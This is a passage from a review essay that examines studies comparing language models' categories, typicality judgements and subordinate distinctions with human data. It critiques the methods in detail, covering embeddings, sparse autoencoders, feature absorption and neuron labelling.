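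AMI with human categories averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older and fairly small model trained to fill gaps in sentences, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. However, the paper's detailed results for static embeddings are much lower than its average, ranging from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and from 0.02 to 0.03 for Qwen1.5 72B, a large generative model. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the evidence for good agreement on categories is weaker than its summary suggests.

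For typicality, the researchers compared each item's embedding with that of its category's name. These are some of the rank correlations with the human ratings, for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (word embeddings from 2013) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
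| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | -0.01 |

The paper's main text gives BERT's score as 0.38, which comes from the smallest set, and says that most generative models score below 0.15.

A generative model's input layer is probably a poor place to look for what it has learned about typical birds, because the model can compute most of what it needs in later layers, while Word2Vec has only its embeddings. Llama 3.1 70B can write an essay on penguins, so it is unlikely to have learned less about typical birds than Word2Vec, which only learned which words appear near each other.

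The researchers also tested one later layer in each model, chosen because it gave the best clusters, and the correlations there were usually even weaker. But a layer may separate birds from furniture very well by moving all the birds close together, which would hide the differences between them. Another layer might show typicality better.

### Problems with the typicality score

Several details of the test could lower a model's score even if it had learned typicality well.

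The paper is unclear about what it compared each item with. The main text gives the category's name, but the captions of the detailed tables give the category's centre, meaning the average embedding of its members. The two comparisons can give different results. People say that they sit on chairs but rarely that they sit on furniture, so the embeddings of "chair" and "furniture" may be far apart even if "chair" is near the centre of the furniture words.

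The paper also seems to calculate each correlation across all the categories in a set together, judging by which correlations it marks as statistically significant. Suppose a model and people order three birds (robin, owl, penguin) the same way, and also three pieces of furniture (chair, lamp, rug). People rate the two categories alike, so their combined order is robin, chair, owl, lamp, penguin, rug. But in the model, every bird is closer to the word "bird" than any piece of furniture is to "furniture", so all three birds come first. The rank correlation over the six items is only 0.71, although the model has the right order within both categories.

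A static embedding also combines all the meanings of a word, so the tool "saw" and the past tense of "see" share one embedding. Shani and colleagues say this can't explain their findings, since most of their words have only one or two meanings. Models also split many words into pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' embeddings. Items had an average of 2.19 pieces in Llama and 1.65 in BERT, but the researchers found no link between the number of pieces and the results.

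The study also has no measure of how well people agree with each other about typicality, and its human ratings are about fifty years old. A modern model could reasonably disagree with those ratings about which vehicles or clothes are typical.

Most of the categories are broad, so even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about subordinate distinctions. The test also leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their developers don't release the embeddings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applies the same two questions to sparse features instead of whole embeddings.

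### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. Their measure adds two costs:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For n items, it is

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) × Σ m log₂ m

where m is the number of items in each category. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. The researchers set β, the weight given to spread, to 1.

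If all the items are in one category, the complexity is 0 but the spread is as large as possible. If every item has its own category, the spread is 0 but the complexity is log₂ n, or about 10 bits for 1,049 items. A low L means a few tight categories cover everything.

The models' clusters had a lower L than human categories at every number of clusters tested. But human categories are only lists of words, so the researchers had to measure their spread using embeddings. K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest spread in those same embeddings, which gives the models' clusters a large advantage.

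For example, suppose a model places four things on a line, with a kitchen knife at 0, a dagger at 1, a rolling pin at 3 and a club at 4. K-means groups the two blades together and the two blunt objects together. People might instead separate kitchen tools from weapons. Both groupings have two categories of two items, so their complexity is 1 bit:

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
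| Blades and blunt objects | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Kitchen tools and weapons | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

If we instead arrange the objects by how people use them, with the rolling pin at 1 and the dagger at 3, the scores swap and the human grouping is the efficient one.

The result therefore shows only that human categories aren't the tightest possible clusters in a model's embeddings, which we could already have guessed from an AMI of 0.55. The categories may still be efficient for people, and the model may still have the information it would need to use them. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would also need to measure the spread in a space based on human similarity judgements.

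Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept less compression in return for more flexible reasoning. That may be true, but this measure can't establish it. L also had no clear relationship with the models' general ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was -0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

### Categories during training

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 saved versions from its training. The AMI with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose more slowly. By their estimate, the model reached 80% of its final agreement within the first 10% of training. The best agreement shifted from layer 29 to layer 23, closer to the middle of the network.

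The early rise fits Saxe and colleagues' theory that networks learn broad distinctions first. But the researchers tracked categories and compression, not typicality, so we can't tell whether typicality developed later, at the same time or not at all. They also tracked only one level of category, so the results don't show whether the model learned "dog" before "beagle".

### Below the basic level

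Pedrotti and colleagues tested subordinate categories directly by asking 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of basic categories such as dog, fir and glass. Each person saw 15 or 16 of the 187 basic categories, so about 30 people saw each category. The researchers kept the names that at least a tenth of those people gave. Some categories, such as sunflower, had only one such name, while dog and pasta had 31.

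The researchers then ranked the names by availability, which combines how many people gave a name with how early they gave it. The best model, Nemo-12B, matched 25% of people's most available names and 24% of the names in their top fives. Its top-five overlap was 37% for foods and 36% for animals, but only 16% for body parts and furnishings.

Some of the mismatches were plain errors. Idefics2, an image-and-text model, listed maple and eucalyptus as kinds of fir. Other models listed the calf as a kind of leg. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which did best at giving real names, sometimes extended a pattern too far. Five-armed candelabra exist, but the model also listed one with thirteen arms.

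Other mismatches may be ordinary variation, such as the model listing a husky where people listed a chihuahua. We can't tell how many are, because the researchers don't report how much two groups of 15 Italians would overlap with each other. If two such groups shared only half their top fives, 24% would look much better, because we would compare it with 50% instead of 100%.

### A category's name inside its examples

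Pedrotti and colleagues also tested whether models could identify a category from its examples. They wrote sentences of the form "*A*, *B* and *C* are types of *X*", with up to ten of people's most available examples, and tried every possible category as *X*. The model's choice was the category that gave the sentence with the lowest perplexity, meaning the sentence that was most probable according to the model.

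As reported earlier, models chose the right basic category 84% to 98% of the time and the right superordinate category only 38% to 64% of the time, even though the superordinate category is easier to guess. A random choice would be right about 8% of the time with 12 superordinate categories and about 0.5% of the time with 187 basic ones.

But the examples often contain the basic category's name, as *abete di Natale* ("Christmas tree") contains *abete* ("fir"). Language models tend to give a word a higher probability when it has just appeared, so a list full of *abete* makes the ending "are types of *abete*" more likely, without doing the same for the superordinate word *pianta* ("plant").

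*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) shows how much category names can affect a model's accuracy. It tested models on several existing taxonomies, and accuracy usually fell from the broadest categories to the narrowest. But accuracy rose toward the narrow end in one taxonomy where narrow categories have names similar to those of the categories above them. It also rose at the last level of a taxonomy of living things, where species names usually contain the genus name, as *Panthera leo* contains *Panthera*. The study scored models against the taxonomies rather than against people, so it doesn't measure agreement with people.

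Copying probably doesn't explain all of the models' success with basic categories. They did almost perfectly on animals, and many familiar dog names, such as Labrador and chihuahua, don't contain the word for dog. Repeating the test without any examples that contain the category's name would show how much copying matters.

Some of the 12 categories in the superordinate test also overlapped, such as "furniture" and "furnishing", or "kitchen" and "housing". People might also hesitate over how to classify a kitchen cupboard, and the study doesn't report human accuracy for comparison. The gap between 98% and 64% is therefore weak evidence that models understand basic categories better than superordinate ones.

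### Choosing the more typical kind

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence about the most available example in a category than to the same sentence about the least available one. For instance, they compared "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" with "a shot glass is a type of glass". Random guessing would be right half the time.

The scores ranged from 42% to 73% when the researchers grouped categories by how many kinds people had named. Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, with 73% on categories with up to five kinds and 61% on those with more than ten. The researchers also grouped the pairs by how much more available one example was than the other:

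| Difference in availability between the two examples | Number of pairs | Average of the eight models | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 57 | 47% | 59% |
| Medium | 55 | 52% | 61% |
| Large | 75 | 61% | 70% |

Models did better when people clearly preferred one example. We would expect this if the models have learned some of the human ranking, since the right answer is less certain when people only slightly prefer one example. But each group has only 55 to 75 pairs, so a model that guessed at random could easily score anywhere from 39% to 61%, and most individual scores are within that range.

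Sentence probability is also an imperfect measure of typicality. A model may give a sentence a low probability because it contains a rare word or an awkward phrase, even if the example is typical. So these results show weak sensitivity to typicality below the basic level, but they don't measure how well a model would do if asked directly which kind of glass was more typical.

### Knowing more orchids than people do

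Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers named five. The human figure may be low because the final dataset left out names that fewer than a tenth of people gave, though few people could name 26 orchids.

A model can disagree with people here because it names more examples than they do. A list of 26 orchids can include all five human answers and still have a poor overlap score, because the score uses only the top five.

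But the same model produced many names that may not refer to anything. The researchers checked each name against a large collection of Italian text. Across all the plant categories, about a third of Llama 3.1 70B's names never appeared in it. One was "red California fir", which seems to be modelled on names like "red fir" and "Douglas fir". Some of the missing names may be real but too rare to appear in the collection.

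A long list is therefore not enough to show expertise. Testing for it would require a comparison with people who know orchids well, and Pedrotti and colleagues didn't recruit experts.

### Asking for a rating

Researchers can also ask a model how typical something is, which usually gives much closer agreement with people than embeddings do. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. Earlier work with less direct methods found weaker agreement. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested how strongly models accepted statements such as "football is a sport", and found that typicality had only a moderate influence, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.41.

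Asking may not explain the whole improvement, because the studies also used different models, items and people. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these factors because it includes several of the models that Shani and colleagues tested. Ogg and colleagues asked models to rate how similar two things are, such as a cow and a goat, and compared their answers with those of eight people who had rated every pair of 67 object words. The table compares the results for things in the same category with the typicality scores from Shani and colleagues' largest set. Ogg and colleagues prompted the first four models for ratings, but both studies used embeddings for GloVe, an older set of word embeddings like Word2Vec.

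| Model | Typicality, from embeddings (Shani and colleagues) | Similarity within a category (Ogg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The four generative models did far better when prompted. But GloVe, which cannot be prompted, improved by a similar amount, so much of the increase must come from the task, the items or the raters. To measure the effect of prompting, researchers would need to use both methods with the same model and items.

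The scores of newer models in the same study were higher still:

| Model | Same category (cow and goat) | Different categories (cow and phone) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

(Newer models have since replaced the three closed ones.)

Agreement was generally higher for the finer comparisons, shown in the first column. Most image models on the Levels test also matched people better on three beagles than on a dog, a truck and a teapot. One reason may be restriction of range. The better models gave nearly all pairs from different categories a similarity close to zero, which left little variation to compare with people's ratings. Ogg and colleagues think people see some connections between categories that the models do not capture.

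The comparison doesn't cover subordinate categories, since a cow and a goat are different basic kinds of animal. It also included only eight people, and the models matched the group's average better than they matched individuals. None of the models varied between runs the way people differ from one another, even though the researchers gave the model a different name, such as "Ms. Olson", for each run.

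### Typicality in five languages

People who speak different languages also disagree about which examples are typical. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compared lists of examples that speakers of English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese had given for eight categories, such as fruits, sports and professions. Examples that more people gave were treated as more typical. The average rank correlation between two languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71 and was highest between English and French. The median correlation was 0.79 for sports but -0.11 for professions.

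The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a 35-year-old from each country and rate the examples from 1 to 10 in that country's language. They averaged ten ratings for each example. Its agreement with people varied a lot:

| Language | Rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini and people |
|---|---|
| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

On this measure, the model agreed with Americans about as well as French people did. The comparison is rough because the researchers compared languages using only the examples that all five shared, often about ten per category, but compared the model with people using every example.

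The Portuguese score may be low mainly because the lists came from children aged 3 to 12, while the model was answering as an adult. The German lists came from only 20 people, so they are probably noisy. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the pattern well. The model did slightly better in French than in English, although by one estimate French made up only about 3% of its training data and English 28%.

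The model's ratings were also more alike across languages than people's lists were, except in comparisons involving Portuguese. For fruits, the median correlation between languages was 0.89 for the model and 0.42 for people. The model may be applying much the same idea of a typical fruit to countries where people's ideas differ. It could therefore agree closely with American raters but less with people elsewhere.

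High agreement between languages can also be misleading. "Football" is a typical sport in both the United States and Europe, but the word means a different game in each. A score that only compares words counts this as agreement.

Shani and colleagues also machine-translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, and again found weak typicality scores. But they didn't collect new ratings, so they were comparing the models' results in those languages with the original raters' opinions. If Spanish speakers agree with Americans at only 0.63, as Gupta and colleagues found, even a model that matched Spanish speakers exactly would fall short of a perfect score.

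### Tests of newer models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the largest recent test. Parikh gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the answers with the first examples that American students gave in a study from around 2004.

The models' answers were much more concentrated than people's. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. When asked for a fruit, about 14% of people named an orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

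In a further comparison of 14 categories, each model's most frequent answer counted as one vote. People had also given 92% of the winning examples, but the most common example was the same for models and people in only five categories.

These results don't contradict the high correlations for ratings. A model that rates the oak 9.5 and the maple 9.4 could match people's ratings almost perfectly and still answer "oak" every time. Training seems to encourage models to always give their top answer. Parikh tested versions of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from different stages of its training. The share of its answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% to 54% when its developers trained it on example conversations, partly because it learned to answer questions at all. But the earlier version already ranked the favourite first among the models' common answers in 68% of categories,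 so much of the order existed before this training.

Word frequency doesn't explain the models' answers either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 answers for vegetables were carrots and 4 were potatoes.

Abstract concepts may be harder for models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, connect abstract words to sensory, social and other kinds of experience. All 21 models were far below the human ceiling. Even when a model mentioned a kind of experience about as often as people did, it often linked that kind of experience to different concepts.

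None of these tests compares a current frontier model's agreement with people across the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels. *Subcategory vs category fluency* (Rofes, van Dijk and Zemla, 2026) comes closest. People and a version of the open model Mistral 24B, adapted for Dutch, listed examples of broad categories and narrower ones: animals and farm animals, foods and fruits, and transport and bike parts. The human and model lists had some similarities, but the study's main purpose was to find ideas to test on people.

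Their narrower categories also aren't subordinate ones like "beagle". Farm animals include several basic kinds, such as cows and sheep, and people group them by where they live and what they are for. A handlebar isn't a kind of transport. A test of category levels would need to ask the same question about animals, dogs and beagles, and measure a separate human ceiling for each.

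## Do neurons and sparse features show fine distinctions that whole embeddings hide?

The lowest typicality scores for language models come from comparing whole embeddings, which can hide a small but important difference. Suppose a model represents a robin as 100 equally strong and independent features, and a penguin as the same features without "can fly". Their embeddings would look almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, but a list of their features would show the difference.

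Researchers get such lists from sparse autoencoders or from individual neurons. Both methods partly recover broad categories, but neither has yet shown that models agree with people about finer distinctions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original state from that list. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe these two steps with equations of this form:

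f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's state, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt state. The autoencoder learns the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the second equation adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

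Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, each state has 640 numbers. One dictionary for this model has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 60 to 150 should be active at a time.

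The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction and adds up the directions of all the concepts present. A model can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as the directions overlap only slightly. This is called superposition, and it would make a single neuron respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

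Sparse features may match human concepts better than raw embeddings do. The students in Rosch and colleagues' study described each object by listing a few of its attributes, and a short list of active features resembles that more than an embedding of 640 numbers does. But the training loss only rewards reconstructing the embedding accurately from few features, not matching how people think, so researchers still have to test whether the features match human concepts.

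### Neurons that detect a concept

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in ordinary neurons instead. For a concept such as "cat", they took 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by a language model, and tested how well each neuron's activity separated the two sets. They scored each neuron by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.29 for a neuron that responded at random. They called neurons that scored above 0.5 "experts" on the concept.

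To measure the similarity of two concepts, the researchers divided the number of experts they share by the number that are experts on either. If "cat" and "dog" have 1,000 experts each and share 500, their similarity is 500/1,500, or 0.33. The researchers compared these scores with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs:

| Compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Neurons in Pythia 70M | 0.70 |
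| Neurons in Pythia 1B | 0.77 |
| Neurons in Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| Word embeddings, best result | 0.25 |
| Other people | 0.84 |

(Pythia is a family of open models with many saved versions from training, which makes it convenient for research.)

The comparison with embeddings gives the neurons an advantage, because the researchers computed each embedding from a single word but chose each concept's neurons using hundreds of sentences, which make it clear whether "apple" means the fruit or the company. However, the conference version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* also compares the neurons with sentence embeddings, and the neurons still agree with people better.

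The high correlation is weak evidence about fine distinctions, because the word pairs come from many domains. Neurons that respond to animals in general could produce a high correlation by making "cat" and "dog" similar, without making "cat" any closer to "cheetah" than to "horse". To rule this out, we would need the correlation within each domain, which the paper's main results don't include.

The way the researchers chose the neurons makes this more likely. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 sentences about other concepts are about other animals, and that a neuron responds equally to every sentence about any animal. Then about 400 of the 420 sentences that activate it are about cats, so its average precision is about 0.95. It easily counts as an expert on cats, even though it responds the same way to sentences about horses.

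Fedzechkina and colleagues did find many neurons that respond to a whole domain. Of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". The figure was 76% for sports and 32% for occupations. When the researchers paired each broad concept with the wrong set of narrower ones, the overlap was below 15% in every domain. These results support premise 1 (agreement is good for broad everyday categories) more than they count against premise 2 (agreement fails for finer ones).

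The test may also be too easy, as the researchers acknowledge. The 70M model did nearly as well as the 12B model, which is about 170 times larger. Neurons that passed a stricter threshold took longer to settle during training. This would fit Saxe and colleagues' theory that fine distinctions come later, if those neurons detect narrower concepts.

### Typicality with sparse features

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (by Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak) examines differences between members of the same category. It repeats Shani and colleagues' test of robins and penguins, but measures the overlap between sets of active sparse features instead of the distance between embeddings. The researchers put each word in the sentence "This is a …", recorded which features were active on the word, and compared each item's active features with those for its category's name.

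In Gemma 3 270M, the main model, rank correlations with people's typicality judgments were scattered around zero for most categories, and seven other models gave similarly weak results. Unlike Shani and colleagues, the researchers clearly calculated a separate correlation for each category, so mixing categories can't explain the low correlations.

Sparse features also didn't recover the categories themselves much better than whole states did. The table shows the AMI with human categories at each model's best layer. Most models had several dictionaries of different sizes and densities, so the last column gives the range across them.

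| Model | Whole states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In each of the three largest Gemma models, the best of six dictionaries scored slightly higher than the whole states. This isn't a clear advantage, because the features had six chances to score well.

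The typicality test has a serious weakness, because it treats features as either on or off. Suppose a "bird" feature has a strength of 9 for "robin" and 3 for "penguin". A model that has learned typicality should show this kind of difference, but the test records only that the feature is on for both. The overlap also counts every feature equally, so a feature for some aspect of a word's grammar matters as much as one for birds. Ranking the items by the strength of the "bird" feature alone would be a better test.

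The near-zero correlations are compatible with the 0.79 that Fedzechkina and colleagues found, although both studies measured overlap between sets of units. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared words across domains, using hundreds of sentences for each concept, while the near-zero correlations come from comparing words within categories, using one short sentence for each. A model that has learned the domains but not the structure within them would produce both results, but so would a difference in how well the two methods work. Applying the neuron method to words within a category, such as "robin" and "penguin", would help separate these explanations.

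### A shovel and a yellow shovel

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing those for "shovel". *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives. The researchers always looked at the features active on the noun, and calculated the share that disappeared:

lost share = features active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel" / all features active for "shovel"

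The lost share was usually between 20% and 60%. After one adjective, it reached about 50% in the deeper layers of most models. Four more adjectives raised it by about 20 points, but the first usually had the largest effect.

The researchers describe this as a mismatch with human judgement, but they assumed what people would judge and didn't collect any ratings. The assumption is surely right for a yellow shovel. However, some of their adjectives described size or condition, and people might well think a badly damaged umbrella is a poorer example of an umbrella.

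We also can't conclude that the model represents the yellow shovel as less of a shovel, because a state contains more than the meaning of a word. For example, one feature might be active only when a noun comes straight after "a", and adding "yellow" should turn it off. Sorting the lost features into those about shovels and those about the rest of the sentence would make the result much easier to interpret.

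Treating features as on or off may exaggerate the change here too. In the middle layers of the main model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Around 80% of these were close to the activation threshold on the noun, so a modest fall in strength could have turned them off. In Mistral 7B, however, nearly all such features were well below the threshold.

The method works on artificial data. When the researchers built states from known features, the features for a combination overlapped with the expected set by about 0.8 to 1.0 in most tests, where 1 is a perfect match. They also added random feature directions to real states to test whether interference between overlapping directions could explain the losses. Interference could explain some of the losses, but it didn't reproduce their increase in deeper layers.

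### Features that split and features that go silent

A dictionary can also miss a category that the model represents. Chanin and colleagues studied this with the first letters of words, because everyone agrees that "short" starts with S. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model.

In one dictionary, the researchers found separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lower-case l, where a smaller dictionary might have a single feature for both. This is called feature splitting. Similarly, a mathematics feature might split into features for algebra and geometry as the dictionary grows. Splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the parts. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a punctuation feature can split into features for commas, periods and question marks without leaving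 one for punctuation in general.

A more misleading failure is feature absorption. The same team found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on many such words but not on "short", which had a feature of its own. To find out where the information about the S had gone, they did three things:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's state. The probe recognised that "short" starts with S, so the information was there.
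2. They switched off the "short" feature. The model became much less likely to name S as the first letter, so this feature was supplying the information.
3. They removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed in the probe's S direction, then switched off what was left. This no longer had much effect, so the S part was what mattered.

The penalty on feature strength explains why this happens. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" both have length 1 and are at right angles. Rebuilding the state with both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same state at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the general "starts with S" feature inactive.

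Absorption happens when one feature implies another. In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only when another did, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of real dictionaries they tested.

Taxonomies have this structure, since every beagle is a dog. If a dictionary has both a "dog" feature and a "beagle" feature, the "dog" feature may not activate on beagles. A researcher who compared the active features could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat beagles as dogs. Absorption might affect typical examples most, because common breeds such as the Labrador are probably more likely to get their own features.

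### Who sets the level of detail?

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which partly determines how fine its features are. Suppose a small dictionary has one "dog" feature, and a large one has a feature for each breed but none for dogs in general. A beagle and a poodle share a feature in the small dictionary but none in the large one, so their measured overlap differs even though the model is the same. A beagle feature in a dictionary therefore isn't good evidence that "beagle" is a natural unit for the model.

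The number of features active at a time also matters. Chanin and colleagues found that when few were active, the first-letter features rarely responded to the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and that the opposite happened when many were active. Some features also combine simpler ones. A dictionary can reduce its sparsity penalty by using one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

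Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of their features when trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting values. This figure covers coarse and fine features together, so it doesn't show whether fine features are less likely to be shared.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and don't need a second network. The choice of sentences can still affect which neurons count as experts, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.8 when they repeated the selection with different ones. In Cammarata's image models, the level of detail depended on the size of the network. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. The level of detail in a model's neurons is better evidence about its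 own concepts than the number of features in a dictionary trained afterwards.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries after the Russian dolls, try to keep several levels of detail at once. The first group of features has to rebuild the state alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on:

loss = Σ α_k × (‖x − x̂_k‖² + λ_k Σ f_k)

Here k numbers the groups from smallest to largest, f_k is the list of strengths in group k, x̂_k is the state rebuilt from that group, and α_k is the group's weight. If the smallest group has a "dog" feature but no room for a "beagle" feature, it needs the "dog" feature to rebuild a state that contains a beagle. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active, which reduces absorption in nested dictionaries.

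However, all the Gemma 3 dictionaries in *Beyond a Bag of Features* were nested, and their features still didn't match human typicality. Nesting also didn't clearly reduce the share of features lost when the researchers added an adjective, so absorption probably isn't the main cause of those losses.

### Testing a label with near misses

Researchers usually label a feature or neuron by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what those passages have in common. They can then check whether the label predicts activity on other passages, but how hard the check is depends on which passages they choose.

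Suppose a neuron responds to any hound, but its label is "beagle". We test the label on 100 passages that activate the neuron, 90 about beagles and 10 about other hounds, and on 100 random passages that don't mention dogs. The label correctly predicts whether the neuron responds for 190 of the 200 passages, or 95%. If we instead use 50 passages about beagles and 50 about basset hounds, the neuron responds to all of them, and the label is right only half the time.

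The basset hounds are near misses, meaning cases that fall just outside the label. Any claim about fine distinctions needs near misses, because only they can show whether "beagle", "hound" or "dog" is the right label. Contrast sets use near misses to test a whole model.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify the right subject, but it isn't evidence that they get the concept's boundaries right, as the beagle example shows.

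Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in another Qwen model have one main job, when he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He acknowledges that this estimate depends on what counts as one job, and the same is true of similar claims by Tigges and colleagues. A neuron that responds to beagles and basset hounds has one job if we treat hounds as one concept, and two if we treat each breed as its own. This ambiguity is a major problem for testing whether neurons match people's fine concepts, though only a minor one for testing whether they are readable.

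The neuron for cats and cars shows how a label can change. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A direct test would be to show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without V shapes. The same article quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch.

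The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also be unrepresentative. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its effect on the network, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations. The two findings may be compatible, since even 3% of a large collection of text contains far more passages than anyone would read to label a neuron.

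A label can also describe a neuron's inputs correctly but miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to say "John", whether the name refers to the author of the fourth Gospel or to the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Judging by its inputs alone, we might think the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects.

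Being able to read individual neurons may not be enough to understand a fine distinction, because a model uses so many at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active for each token to predict text nearly as well as it does with all of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. If a distinction depends on a combination of thousands of neurons, the label of any one of them may not describe it.

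### Decodable, used and correctly labelled

When researchers say that a model has a concept, they may mean any of these:

1. The distinction is decodable, so a simple classifier can read it from the model's internal state.
2. The model uses the distinction, so changing that part of its state changes what it does.
3. A feature's label matches the human concept, so the feature is active in the cases people would include and silent in those they would exclude.

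For "short", the probe could detect the initial S and the model used it to name the first letter, but the feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate.

A distinction can also be decodable without the model using it. For instance, a probe might detect from a model's state whether a story is about a beagle or a basset hound, even if the model would continue both stories the same way. The expert neurons that Fedzechkina and colleagues found are evidence only that concepts are decodable. The researchers considered activating the neurons to see how the model's text changed, but decided against it, partly because the result depends on how many neurons they activate.

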